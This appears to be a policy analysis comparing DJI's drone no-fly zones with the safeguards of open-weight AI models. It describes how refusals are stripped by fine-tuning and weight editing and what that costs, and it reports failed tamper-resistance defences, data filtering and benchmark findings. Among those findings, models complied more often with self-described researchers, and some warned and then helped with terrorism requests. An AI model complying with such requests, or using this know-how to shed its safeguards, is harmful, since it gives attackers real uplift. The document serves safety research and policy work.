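Some people suspected a political motive. The pilots' association AOPA noted that the US announcement came ten days after the Department of Commerce took a first step towards a possible ban on DJI's drones. DJI denied any connection and said it had planned the change months earlier. The European rollout supports the denial, since it started a year before the Commerce notice. Pressure from Washington could still have made DJI less willing to help the US authorities.

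DJI did not list tampering among its reasons for dropping the blocks. A company might prefer not to mention it, but DJI kept its blocks in the United States for more than seven years after the trade in removing them became public, so it evidently tolerated some evasion. Blocking lawful customers was a continuing burden, and no regulator required it. On this reading, DJI's decision is weak evidence that companies abandon safeguards because users remove them. It better supports the view that a voluntary safeguard can disappear when it annoys customers and other companies or governments have taken over some of its work. Paterson and Khalil see the episode as showing a basic limit of policies that depend on a manufacturer's cooperation, and the same limit would apply to refusal training wherever no law requires it.

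### What the limits achieved

The best measurement comes from Tampa, Florida, where Wallace, Kiernan and colleagues put a receiver on a roof for 19 days in early 2018 to pick up signals between DJI drones and their controllers (*Evaluating Small UAS Operations and National Airspace System Interference Using AeroScope*, 2019). They logged 258 flights by 77 drones and compared the locations with DJI's map, which then had four kinds of zone. Because the zones overlap, some flights count more than once.

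| Zone | What a pilot had to do to fly there | Flights detected, out of 258 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Nothing, though the app showed a message | 227 |
| Enhanced Warning | Override the restriction in the app | 129 |
| Authorization | Unlock the zone with a verified DJI account | 2 |
| Restricted | Ask DJI to unlock the zone | 0 |

Pilots flew freely where they only had to tap the screen to proceed, but almost never where they needed a verified account or DJI's permission. Wallace and colleagues concluded that geofencing works only if it restricts the flight in some way. A separate study at Daytona Beach reached the same conclusion, according to AVweb's *ERAU Study Finds Drone Collision Risks Near Airports*. If that is right, DJI removed the effective part of its system when it dropped the account and permission requirements and kept the on-screen prompt.

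The Tampa figures can't show what pilots would have done without the zones. The strictest zones cover places such as airports and prisons, where many hobbyists would not have flown anyway, and the study doesn't estimate how many flights to expect there by chance. It is also weakest on pilots who modify their drones to evade controls, the group most relevant to the comparison with AI. The receiver detected only DJI drones, and the "1001" firmware later hid drones from this type of receiver. Any pilot who had already managed that in 2018 would be missing from the data.

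Evidence about careless pilots is mostly anecdotal. In Commercial UAV News' *Understanding and Contextualizing the DJI Drones GEO System Updates*, an employee of a counter-drone company recalls watching someone in restricted airspace switch a drone off and on, apparently puzzled that the motors would not start. The delay gave police time to reach the pilot before the drone left the ground. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) reports that Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, wrote after the US change that there had been "substantial evidence" over the years that geofencing made aviation safer. He had also defended the system while he worked for the company.

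Determined pilots did get past the built-in no-fly zones. A security contractor in Washington said every DJI drone seen over the city had been altered to fly there, according to The Droning Company's *Hackers Deleting Drone No Fly Zones*. Officials thought the pilots were mostly joyriders and people who wanted a good photograph, not foreign agents. The contractor's remark is weaker evidence against the zones than it seems, because if they kept every unaltered drone on the ground, people would see only altered ones and wouldn't know how many pilots had given up.

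The counter-drone company Dedrone counted more than 12,600 drones breaking no-fly rules around US events in 2024, 8 per cent more than the year before, according to *Why DJI's Decision to Stop Geofencing Hurts the NFL* (Commercial UAV News, 2025). DJI was still using geofencing to block flights in the United States in both years. Some of these drones may have had altered firmware, but others may not have been made by DJI, or may have missed a temporary restriction because they were offline before take-off.

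Single accidents are even weaker evidence. On 9 January 2025, four days before the US change, a DJI drone damaged a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles. Hunterbrook Media presents the collision as a sign of what drones without geofencing could do, but AOPA notes that the aircraft's path that day seems to have stayed outside the restricted area, in which case geofencing would have been irrelevant.

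A comparison of flights before and after DJI's withdrawal would be much better evidence, but none appears to have been published. DJI says that Europe has seen "no evidence of increased risk" since the change there, but does not say who looked for it. By contrast, ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a study for the FAA, predicts more flights into airports, prisons and other protected places. Its data end before the US change, so the prediction is untested. While the blocks were still in force, the researchers recorded some flights that appeared to be forbidden, including one over a federal prison in Terre Haute, Indiana. Receivers at the same sites in Indiana and Florida could now show whether such flights have become more common.

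## How easily can the safeguards of an open-weight model be removed?

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that in 2026 the AI company Anthropic spent roughly $4,400 on computing to remove the refusals from GLM-5.3, a leading open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. That is more than ten times what drone owners paid in 2017 to remove DJI's no-fly zones, but removing refusals from small models costs far less. Researchers have found ways to make removal harder, but they have tested them mostly on small models, and the gains are modest or come with drawbacks.

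### Why refusal comes off and ability stays

Refusal is a thin layer over abilities that the developer wants to keep because they make the model useful. The developer also trains the model to be helpful, so a dangerous request triggers two conflicting tendencies, one to help and one to decline. If someone weakens the tendency to decline, the model helps with the dangerous request.

Anyone with the weights can remove a model's safeguards by training it further or by editing the weights directly. Neither method has to teach the model anything dangerous. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) point out in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that ordinary models already give some harmful answers in specialised fields before anyone fine-tunes them. Attackers who fine-tune a model are often only removing its refusals.

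Safeguards can also be weakened by accident. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can have this effect. A company that adapts a model to its own paperwork could make it less cautious without noticing. Such accidents are probably the clearest sign of how fragile the safeguards are. Drones have no real equivalent, since fitting a better camera doesn't disable a geofence.

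Closed models have the same weakness when their developers sell fine-tuning as a service. In 2023 researchers used such a service to remove the safety behaviour from a commercial model for a few dollars. But these developers can inspect what customers train the model on, or stop selling the service.

### What it takes with a large model

In 2023 Simon Lermen and two colleagues cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta to about 1 per cent for less than $200. Parameters are a model's weights, and their number measures its size. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, forty times as many. Removing safeguards gets harder as models grow, and at the largest sizes it doesn't always go smoothly. But researchers have removed the safeguards from Kimi K3's trillion-parameter predecessor, and Anthropic has described in fairly close detail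 what removal takes, based on its test of GLM-5.3.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tried several simple ways around GLM-5.3's safeguards in simulated settings and succeeded between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The 100 per cent came from the version whose weights Anthropic had edited, which complied in all 50 runs, according to Vonk. The editing had cut its refusals of clearly harmful requests from over 90 per cent to between 2 and 12 per cent, and took about 2,200 hours of graphics-processor time. Anthropic estimated that a team that had done it before would need about 600 hours, or $1,200. Neither figure includes the wages of people with the skills to do the editing.

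None of these attacks worked on Claude, Anthropic's own model, with its safeguards on, mostly because Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights. Of the three methods Vonk lists, Anthropic could try only the mildest on Claude, a misleading prompt, because the other two need access that its customers don't have. Claude refused the misleading prompt, whereas GLM-5.3 complied 64 per cent of the time, so the two companies' refusal training also explains some of the difference.

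Anthropic sells a competing product and has an obvious interest in showing that open weights are unsafe, as Vonk notes. But other people had posted altered versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its release, so the main finding doesn't depend on Anthropic's account. Anthropic wrote that Z.ai had released the model "without meaningful safeguards", while Z.ai said it had held the weights back for two weeks after the launch on 14 August to finish safety evaluation and hardening. Vonk thinks both statements can be true, because whatever Z.ai added in those two weeks could be removed.

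Z.ai acknowledges that malicious users can strip out safety features in the framework by Tse and colleagues, which it wrote jointly with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. Tse and colleagues add that the largest models need so much computing power and expertise that the risk is concentrated among well-resourced groups. This argument is more convincing for running such a model than for removing its safeguards. GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware, which few people own, though they can rent it. A bill of $1,200 to $4,400 would stop a casual user but not a criminal gang, and only one capable team has to pay it if that team then shares the result.

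Safeguards are not clearly harder to remove from newer models than from older ones. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compares recent models from four families (Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma, the Allen Institute's Olmo, and Mistral Small) with their predecessors, using 972 harmful requests and two removal methods. Whether the newer models' safeguards were harder to remove varied by family. For one method, the average trend changed direction depending on which family the researchers left out.

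The results were also noisy. When the researchers repeated a removal on one of the smaller models with different random starting points, the share of refusals that survived had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. They estimated that two models have to differ by about 26 points before the difference exceeds that noise. A developer that removed the safeguards from its own model once and found that many refusals survived could therefore find that fewer survived a second attempt. As of July 2026, no major developer of open-weight models appeared to have published even one such test.

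### What a stripped model loses

If removing a model's refusals damaged it enough, the damage would be a kind of safeguard, because anyone who removed them would also lose much of the help they wanted. Models with their refusals removed can also behave differently from the originals in ways unrelated to refusing.

There was little sign of this with GLM-5.3. Vonk reports that Anthropic found no drop in the stripped model's performance on science questions, but short questions may not reveal damage that would matter in a task with many steps. The 50 runs don't rule out such damage either, because they measured whether the model went along with an attack, not whether it could carry one out competently.

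Even if removing a model's safeguards makes it noticeably less capable, that loss might not protect anyone for long. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and GLM-5.3 in August. On one of Anthropic's tests, in which models had to take full control of a program by exploiting a flaw in it, GLM-5.2 succeeded at none of 100 tasks and GLM-5.3 at 4 per cent of them. If removing its safeguards had reduced GLM-5.3 to GLM-5.2's level on that test, the loss would have amounted to about two months of progress. Attackers can also try stripped versions of several models and keep the one that lost the least capability. The damage therefore hinders people who can tell a good answer from a bad one, but doesn't stop them. Novices may be worse off, because a damaged model can give wrong answers that sound confident.

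### How much the safeguards do while they are in place

Removing a model's safeguards matters less if they were weak to begin with. In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorists' use of technology, published the pilot of a benchmark that tests such safeguards. It graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. The models, 23 open-weight and four closed, ranged from 7 billion parameters to the largest flagships and came from companies in the United States, China, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates.

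The test's requests covered 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse on Tech Against Terrorism's list. The testers made each request as a single written question and didn't follow up, try to trick a model or ask again after a refusal. Real users can keep trying, so the organisation regards its figures as lower bounds.

The models refused outright 57 per cent of the time. In another 15 per cent of cases they began with a warning or a refusal and then supplied everything the user had asked for. A quick count could easily mistake these for refusals. Around a third of all responses gave real help towards making a weapon or planning an attack. Two of the 27 models had already lost their safeguards before the test, which raises that share. If every model got the same number of questions, more than a quarter of the other 25 models' responses still gave real help.

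The reason users gave for asking made a large difference. Tech Against Terrorism worded its requests in three ways, with the user declaring a wish to cause harm, giving no purpose, or claiming to be a researcher. Although the technical content was the same, the models complied with 17 per cent of requests that declared harmful intent and 42 per cent of those from self-described researchers.

A safeguard that users can bypass with an unchecked claim resembles the drone zones that pilots in Tampa could override in the app. The developer of a closed model can ask customers to prove who they are before it relaxes a restriction, as DJI did for its stricter zones, but an open-weight model on someone's own computer must rely on what the user types. So even if no one tampers with the model, its refusals to people who claim to be researchers can only be as strict as the developer is willing to be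 with honest researchers.

Refusal rates also varied by subject. The models refused about 80 per cent of requests about explosives, but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about avoiding detection, planning with AI agents and running autonomous operations. Tech Against Terrorism suspects that developers built their safeguards around the requests they expected.

The organisation also tested the common objection that this information is already on the internet. For each request, software ran equivalent web searches and gathered what a competent person could have found from public sources in a similar amount of time. Graders then compared the model's answer with those results. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond the search results, and nine gave answers that were technically accurate and specific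 enough to act on.

This is better evidence of uplift than a count of harmful answers, but "at least one" is an easy threshold to meet when each model answered about 90 questions. The comparison also fixes the time spent searching. Someone with months to search might eventually find the same material, in which case the pilot partly measured speed.

Closed models did not do reliably better than open ones. Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, ranked safest, with the Chinese company MiniMax close behind. Tech Against Terrorism described the closed models' safeguards as shallow and uneven. Four closed models are too few to compare the two groups properly, but enough to show that keeping the weights private doesn't by itself make a model refuse harmful requests.

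Some harmful uses don't require removing a model's safeguards. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, with the safeguards it was released with, would help develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software. British and American government testers reported something similar about Kimi K3 while Moonshot was still serving the model itself.

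Removing the safeguards still made a large difference in the pilot. The two stripped models complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests, while pretending to be a researcher, the most effective of the three approaches, got 42 per cent across the whole group. An attacker using a stripped model also doesn't need to invent a cover story. But the pilot narrows the contrast between a guarded closed model and an unguarded open one, because the closed model was less well guarded to begin with than people might assume.

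### Attempts to make refusal harder to remove

Developers have tried two main ways of making safeguards last. Tamper-resistant training aims to make the refusals survive an attack on the weights. Unlearning aims to train the dangerous knowledge out of a finished model, so that there is less for an attacker to uncover. (Developers can also filter such material out before training starts, which avoids having to remove it later.)

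Kuo and colleagues tested two of the best-known defences. One is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which trains the model against simulated attacks. At each step, the training program fine-tunes the model towards harmful answers, as an attacker would. It measures how strongly the altered model prefers a harmful answer to a refusal, then adjusts the original weights to weaken that preference. Separate training on harmless text is meant to keep the model useful. After several hundred steps, it should be hard to bring the harmful answers back with ordinary fine-tuning.

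The other defence, SEAM, is meant to make fine-tuning on harmful material ruin the model's general ability. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights in whichever direction reduces the model's errors on the new data. SEAM arranges the weights so that the direction that improves harmful answers is, as far as possible, the opposite of the one that improves harmless answers. It also includes an unlearning step that pushes the model away from harmful answers.

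Researchers test a defence by attacking the protected model, sending it harmful requests and counting how many get a harmful answer. They also check how well the model still does ordinary work. The result depends on which attacks they try. TAR and SEAM were designed to resist fine-tuning, so Kuo and colleagues tried attacks that needed fewer resources and no fine-tuning, including editing the weights. After editing, models with no special protection gave harmful answers to 85 per cent of one set of requests, compared with 73 per cent for models with SEAM and 26 per cent for those with TAR. On two other sets, SEAM was barely better than no protection.

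TAR therefore helped, though it is hard to say how much. On one of the other sets of requests, the paper gives TAR's failure rate as 33 per cent in one place and 77 per cent in another, for what looks like the same test. The counting method also favours the attacker. Kuo and colleagues made up to 96 altered versions of each model and counted a request as a success if any of them answered it, which is closer to what a patient attacker could achieve. When they chose a single version in advance, which is closer to the position of someone who downloads one stripped model and uses it as it comes, TAR's figure on the first set fell from 26 to 6 per cent, about where it had been before the attack. SEAM's was still 58 per cent.

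These defences failed because the knowledge was still in the models and the researchers found a way to reach it that the defences didn't block. SEAM's unlearning step evidently didn't erase much, since a quick edit that taught the model nothing brought back so many harmful answers. Some of those answers may have been useless, because the AI model that judged them assessed whether they were harmful, not whether they were correct. Both defences also tended to make the models worse at following ordinary instructions, so a developer would have to accept worse performance on every harmless request in return for protection against a minority of users.

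Kuo and colleagues added weight editing to the attacks simulated in training, which reduced the success of their attacks by 10 to 20 per cent. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, instead tried to hide the part of the model's internal activity that an attacker has to find before editing it. On an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, this raised the score for refusals that survived the attack by about 2 points, with almost no loss of general ability. On a 9-billion-parameter model from Google, the gain was nearly 15 points, but the model lost more of its usefulness and the rate of harmful output stayed about the same. A defence can apparently make a stripped model refuse more often without reducing its harmful output, which is a reason to be wary of results that count only refusals.

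All of these experiments used models with 9 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3. The defences might work better or worse on models that large, and testing them would be expensive.

Developers of open-weight models can't update the copies that people have downloaded, so they have to commit to a defence when they release the model, and attackers then have as long as they like to study it. If someone invents an attack that defeats it a year later, the developer can only hope that the model is out of date by then. Tamper resistance may still be worth having, because a delay of a year would be useful if other protections improved in the meantime, but none of the experiments shows a delay close to that long.

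### Lawful reasons to want a stripped model

Some people strip models of their safeguards to find out how dangerous the models are. When a model refuses to write an exploit, testers can't tell whether it could have written one, so they need a version that doesn't refuse. Fasano and colleagues had to strip GLM-5.3 to learn how well its safeguards would hold, and Tech Against Terrorism needed its two stripped models to see the worst case. According to Vonk, CAISI tested American models with their safeguards switched off when it compared them with GLM-5.3. Research on tamper resistance also requires stripping models, because researchers can only learn whether a defence works by attacking it.

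Security work is the other strong case. A tester hired by a company to break into its network needs much the same help as a real attacker, and a model can't distinguish the two from the request alone. Defenders may also have to show that a flaw is exploitable before anyone will fix it. Tse and colleagues point out that teams who imitate attackers can use the same public tools that real attackers do, and that defenders can run open-weight models on their own machines to look for flaws and respond to break-ins. A careful firm doesn't want to send details of a client's unpatched weaknesses to another company's servers.

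These arguments support open weights more strongly than they support removing safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that some safety research, including its own work on model transparency, needs access to a model's weights. Much of this research doesn't require removing the model's refusals, and neither does adapting a model to a less common language. The case for removing refusals is strongest where they prevent users from doing their work, but nobody seems to have counted how many users of models without safeguards are in that position.

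Some security testers could use a closed model instead of an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. Anthropic didn't release its Claude Mythos Preview to the public but gave selected defenders access, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. With restricted access, a company can tell testers from attackers by checking who they are, which refusal training can't do. But the company also decides who counts as a defender. A small security firm that is refused access, or can't wait for an answer, may well turn to an open-weight model without safeguards, much as fire crews tired of waiting for DJI's approval were reportedly asking for altered firmware.

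## Is the dangerous capability already in the product, or must it be added?

A drone can drop a bomb only after someone has attached one to it, whereas an AI model may have learned something dangerous before anyone downloads it. The drone comparison is therefore weakest for cyberattacks, where a model's output can be the weapon. The comparison is closer for biological, chemical and explosive weapons, which also require materials and skill. Some developers have tried to keep dangerous abilities out of their models. This worked well for specialised biology in small experimental models, but it only slightly reduced the hacking ability of a large commercial model.

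### The payload

An attacker can usually get a drone. Explosives are harder to get because separate laws control them. About half of the 121 Islamic State drone strikes in one sample used small grenades, and 20 of 22 DJI models sold between 2013 and 2024 could lift one. If nearly any drone can carry a grenade, the Islamic State differed from an ordinary drone owner mainly in having grenades.

An unarmed drone can be dangerous because it can watch a target or hit an aircraft. But these dangers come from seeing and flying, the functions the maker sells it for, and they are much smaller than the danger from a bomb.

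Removing a model's safeguards exposes abilities it already has, so the danger depends mostly on how capable the original model was. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced person could extract from it rather than by how it behaves on release. They also cite evidence that the gap in dangerous abilities between a model with safeguards and the same model without them grows with model size.

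If regulators applied the same rule to drones, they would have to judge every quadcopter by the most dangerous payload anyone could attach to it, and nearly all quadcopters would count as weapons. Regulators can avoid this because other laws cover the explosives. With an AI model, there may be no separate component for another law to cover.

### Where the output is the weapon

Whether a dangerous component must be added to the model depends on the type of harm. In a cyberattack, the exploit does the damage, and a model can write one. If the model is working as an agent, it can also run the code. A model can also write phishing messages and disinformation, which do harm once someone sends them.

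Even so, a cyberattack needs a target with a flaw and some way into it. A joint assessment published in July (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) tested how far Kimi K3 could get by itself. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

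The testers concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone told it to and gave it access to the network. A real attack would often be harder than the simulation, which had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route its designers had built in.

That initial access is the closest thing in a cyberattack to the drone's grenade, because the attacker has to supply it. But unlike a quadcopter, which can't help its owner find explosives, a capable model can help with this part too, by writing a convincing phishing message or looking for a flaw in a public website.

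### Where materials and skill are still needed

A person with a model stripped of its safeguards still needs materials and skill to make a biological, chemical or explosive weapon, much as a person with an unarmed drone needs them to arm it. The same laws make explosives hard to get for a drone owner and for someone who learned about bombs from a chatbot.

A possible equivalent in biology is to require companies that make DNA to order to check the sequences customers request. Tse and colleagues list this among the measures that could make a society more resilient. Like an explosives law, such a check works the same way whichever AI model the customer used, or if the customer used none.

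These outside controls matter more when the model's own safeguards are weak. CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in its comparison.

The drone comparison holds only partly, because a model can help with the missing parts. It can explain why a step failed or suggest a substitute for something that is hard to buy, and in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot some models gave answers that went beyond what a web search turned up. It is uncertain how much this reduces the need for practical skill, because most tests measure what a model knows, and someone can know a laboratory technique well and still fail at it repeatedly.

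A biological weapon could also do far more harm than an armed drone, because a pathogen can spread far beyond the people first exposed to it, while a grenade injures people near where it lands. Even if controls on materials work equally well against both, the failures will be much worse with biological weapons. Acceptable losses from armed drones therefore wouldn't show that equally effective controls are good enough for biology.

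### Leaving the knowledge out

Developers can also try to ship a model that never had the dangerous ability. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough public test of this idea, and was a joint project of the research group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Earlier attempts to remove knowledge from a finished model had failed within a few hundred steps of further training. The researchers tested whether a model that had never read the dangerous material would resist such training better.

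Researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word). They trained one on unfiltered text. For the others, they first removed documents about the kinds of biology that might help someone make a weapon.

The filter worked in two stages. A program first searched every document for words from a list, which an AI model had compiled from about 24,000 specialised biology documents. About 92 per cent of the main training documents contained few enough of these words to be kept without further checks. A small AI classifier, trained to distinguish risky biology from ordinary biology, then checked the rest and discarded those it classed as risky. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training. The researchers also tried a stricter filter, which skipped the classifier and discarded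 every document the word search flagged.

To test what the models had learned, the researchers used exam questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A model can beat chance on such exams without knowing the biology. On the original version, always choosing the longest of the four answers gets 46 per cent right. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never saw the choices side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

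O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that the filters had removed. The models resisted more than ten times as much retraining as the best defences added after training. Retraining on unrelated encyclopedia articles didn't restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid one of the defences added after training. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. But the filters discarded a lot of text, and the researchers warn that this may have effects that standard tests miss.

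They don't think 10,000 steps is a large obstacle. Someone able to run 100 steps of retraining can probably run thousands, and their own attempts took less than a day. They think good training material would be harder to get. The research dataset they used and its exam questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and a set of truly dangerous documents would probably take more expertise.

A filtered model is more like an unarmed drone, because the attacker has to find something the product lacks, which takes money, expertise and time. But the missing part is still information, and the laws that restrict who can have explosives don't cover it.

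The filtered models also had a serious weakness. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the models understood and used it without difficulty. A model that can search the web might therefore find much of the filtered information itself.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search can find the information, the user could have searched for it without the model, so the model probably gives little extra help. This is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a novice who can find the right papers and can't understand them, because models are good at explaining difficult papers. Adding a second defence, which disrupts the model's handling of dangerous text, made the models much worse at using such passages. None of the defences held when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the information.

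The researchers also tried to make the models even more resistant by teaching them false biology. They had an AI model rewrite the specialised documents with errors and included these in the training. This helped little and often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous topics. The researchers suspect that the models learned enough about the subject, even from inaccurate documents, to guess better.

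These results all come from small models that could not hold a conversation and were weaker than other open models of their size. A model hundreds of times larger might work out some of the missing facts from the chemistry and medicine the filter leaves in. Tse and colleagues call filtering one of the most durable defences available, but they note that nobody has established which training texts lead to which abilities.

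Filtering also seems to work better against some dangers than others. In other experiments, filtering out toxic text didn't reliably make models harder to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply. Hacking may fall in between, because it draws on both specialised facts and a broad understanding of how software works.

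### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to remove hacking ability from a much larger model in October 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company noticed its new model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as training went on. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training rewards success. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company said it didn't want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

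Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. Each had three attempts at exploiting recently disclosed flaws in real software, given the source code and a short hint. Constantin (2026) reports the results for both, and for two other open models, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
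| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but the released model still solved well over twice as many tasks as its predecessor. The score rose by about 48 points with the new training and would have risen by about 57 without the removal, so Moonshot prevented roughly a sixth of the increase.

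Most of K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits probably came with its skill at programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep. On one coding test, the model came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A model has to understand how a program works and where it fails, whether it is writing an exploit or fixing the program. A developer may therefore be unable to remove one skill by discarding training documents without damaging the other.

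The timing of the filtering may also have mattered. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training on top, so K3 had already learned whatever was in its original training text. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their training text from the start. A model never trained on text about security might be worse at hacking than K3.1 Pro, but testing this at full size would require repeating a very expensive stage of training.

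Moonshot's figures are also for the model as released, not after someone has retrained it on the missing material. That material is probably easier to find for hacking than for dangerous biology, because defenders publish so much of it to teach each other. So the removal may be less durable than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, as well as smaller.

The removal did achieve something by Moonshot's own standard. K3.1 Pro scored lower than DeepSeek's model, and would have scored higher without the removal. If the test is fair, Moonshot released a strong coding model that is no better at hacking than the best model already freely available. Maier also credits the company for publishing a comparison with and without the removal, which developers rarely do.

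This standard depends on what other developers have released, so a developer can stay just behind the leader every time and still release a more dangerous model each year. Tse and colleagues similarly warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, even when each one looks acceptable.

### How quickly the limits rise

A drone's payload and flight distance limit the harm it can do. These limits have risen, but mostly in ways that don't make a single attack much deadlier. Across the 22 DJI models, top speed rose by an average of about 1.3 miles per hour each year and flight time by about 1.4 minutes. Control range grew the most, from 0.6 miles for the Phantom 1 in 2013 to more than 12 miles for two models released in 2023. DJI measures these figures in ideal conditions, and they would be lower in a city.

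A drone with a longer range lets an attacker stand further away, but the grenade it drops does the same damage. Cargo drones are the main exception because they can carry heavier weapons. One DJI delivery model can carry up to 40 kilograms, though it costs about $17,000 and an attacker would still have to obtain a weapon for it to carry.

Using many drones at once could also raise the limit. A light-show company flew 5,000 together in 2024, and some researchers regard swarms as the most serious future threat from armed drones. But each drone in an armed swarm needs its own munition, so an attacker with ten grenades can drop only ten, even with a thousand drones.

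In July 2026, the closest thing to such a limit for open-weight models was their lag behind the best closed models. On a test of writing exploits for the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent and the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running the attacker's own code on the target, while the best models did so on an average of 20 of 41 tasks. In the simulated company network, where Kimi K3 had reached step 17, the best American models averaged 28.5 steps.

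UK AISI / CAISI tested the American models with some of their safeguards off to measure what the models could do, but ordinary customers get them with the safeguards on. Kimi K3 attempted the attacks with its safeguards on, so the gap between what a criminal could get from the American models and from Kimi K3 was probably smaller than the scores suggest.

The open models' scores were also rising quickly. GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that was best at hacking in June, had reached only step 11 in the same network. On a test by the security company Irregular, every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models began solving tasks in early 2026, and Kimi K3 was also solving some by the summer, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. On Moonshot's own test, the score rose from 33.3 per cent for Kimi K3, released in July, to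 81 per cent for K3.1 Pro, released in October. Moonshot's test must be easier than the browser test, since Kimi K3 solved a third of it, so the October score doesn't show that K3.1 Pro has caught up with the leading models.

Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones vary with what they measure. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the AI Security Institute found that recent open models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, that gap was six to ten months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an average gap of about four months in general ability. The latest figures are from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which measures how long open models took to match the scores of earlier closed ones. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's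 open model Ergo was 177 days behind.

A short average gap doesn't guarantee that every new ability will spread as fast. AISI warned that its figure could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the sudden jumps in hacking ability that came with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Developers who filter their training data might also fall further behind on hacking than on other tasks, though K3.1 Pro's 81 per cent suggests they would have to filter much more than Moonshot did.

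If the gap stays near three months, though, an ability that appears in a closed model in December will be in a downloadable one by about March. A government writing rules for consumer drones in 2013 could expect the ordinary quadcopter to fly much further by 2023 but still be sold without a bomb. With open-weight models, a government that relied on the July assessment of Kimi K3 would have had a more capable successor to assess by November.

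## What difference does it make that a model is a file and a drone is an object?

An armed group that wants a hundred armed drones has to buy, ship and alter a hundred drones, and replace any that crash or get shot down. Once someone has removed a model's safeguards, anyone can copy the result for almost nothing. Controls on buying and shipping, and the evidence purchases leave, are therefore less useful against models than they were against drones. The difference is greatest for small models that run on a laptop. The largest models need expensive computers, so people who want to run them face some of the same obstacles as drone buyers.

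### The Islamic State's suppliers

The Islamic State bought drones and related equipment from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries, according to Rassler. The total combines two separate investigations. Evidence from terrorism cases led to nine companies in the United States and Canada. Serial numbers on drones recovered in Iraq led to seven more sellers, in Lebanon, Turkey, Uzbekistan, India and Kuwait. No company appears in both groups, so there were probably other suppliers that nobody has found.

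The terrorism cases centred on two Bangladeshi brothers who used their technology companies in Britain, Bangladesh and later Spain as cover for sending money and equipment to the Islamic State. From October 2014 to August 2015, one brother bought drone parts, rocket parts and devices for detecting surveillance, often under invented Western-sounding names. Several orders went straight to Şanlıurfa, a Turkish city about an hour's drive from a border town that the Islamic State held. On one day in March 2015, he placed the same order for drone parts 12 times with one company, spending more than $16,000.

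These purchases appear to have been legal, and most of the sellers shipped the goods. One seller cancelled an order because the delivery address didn't match the buyer's payment account, and Turkish authorities stopped a package of rocket test kits and sent it back. Rassler, citing an FBI agent, thinks the parts were for a project to counter American military drones, not for the quadcopters that dropped grenades.

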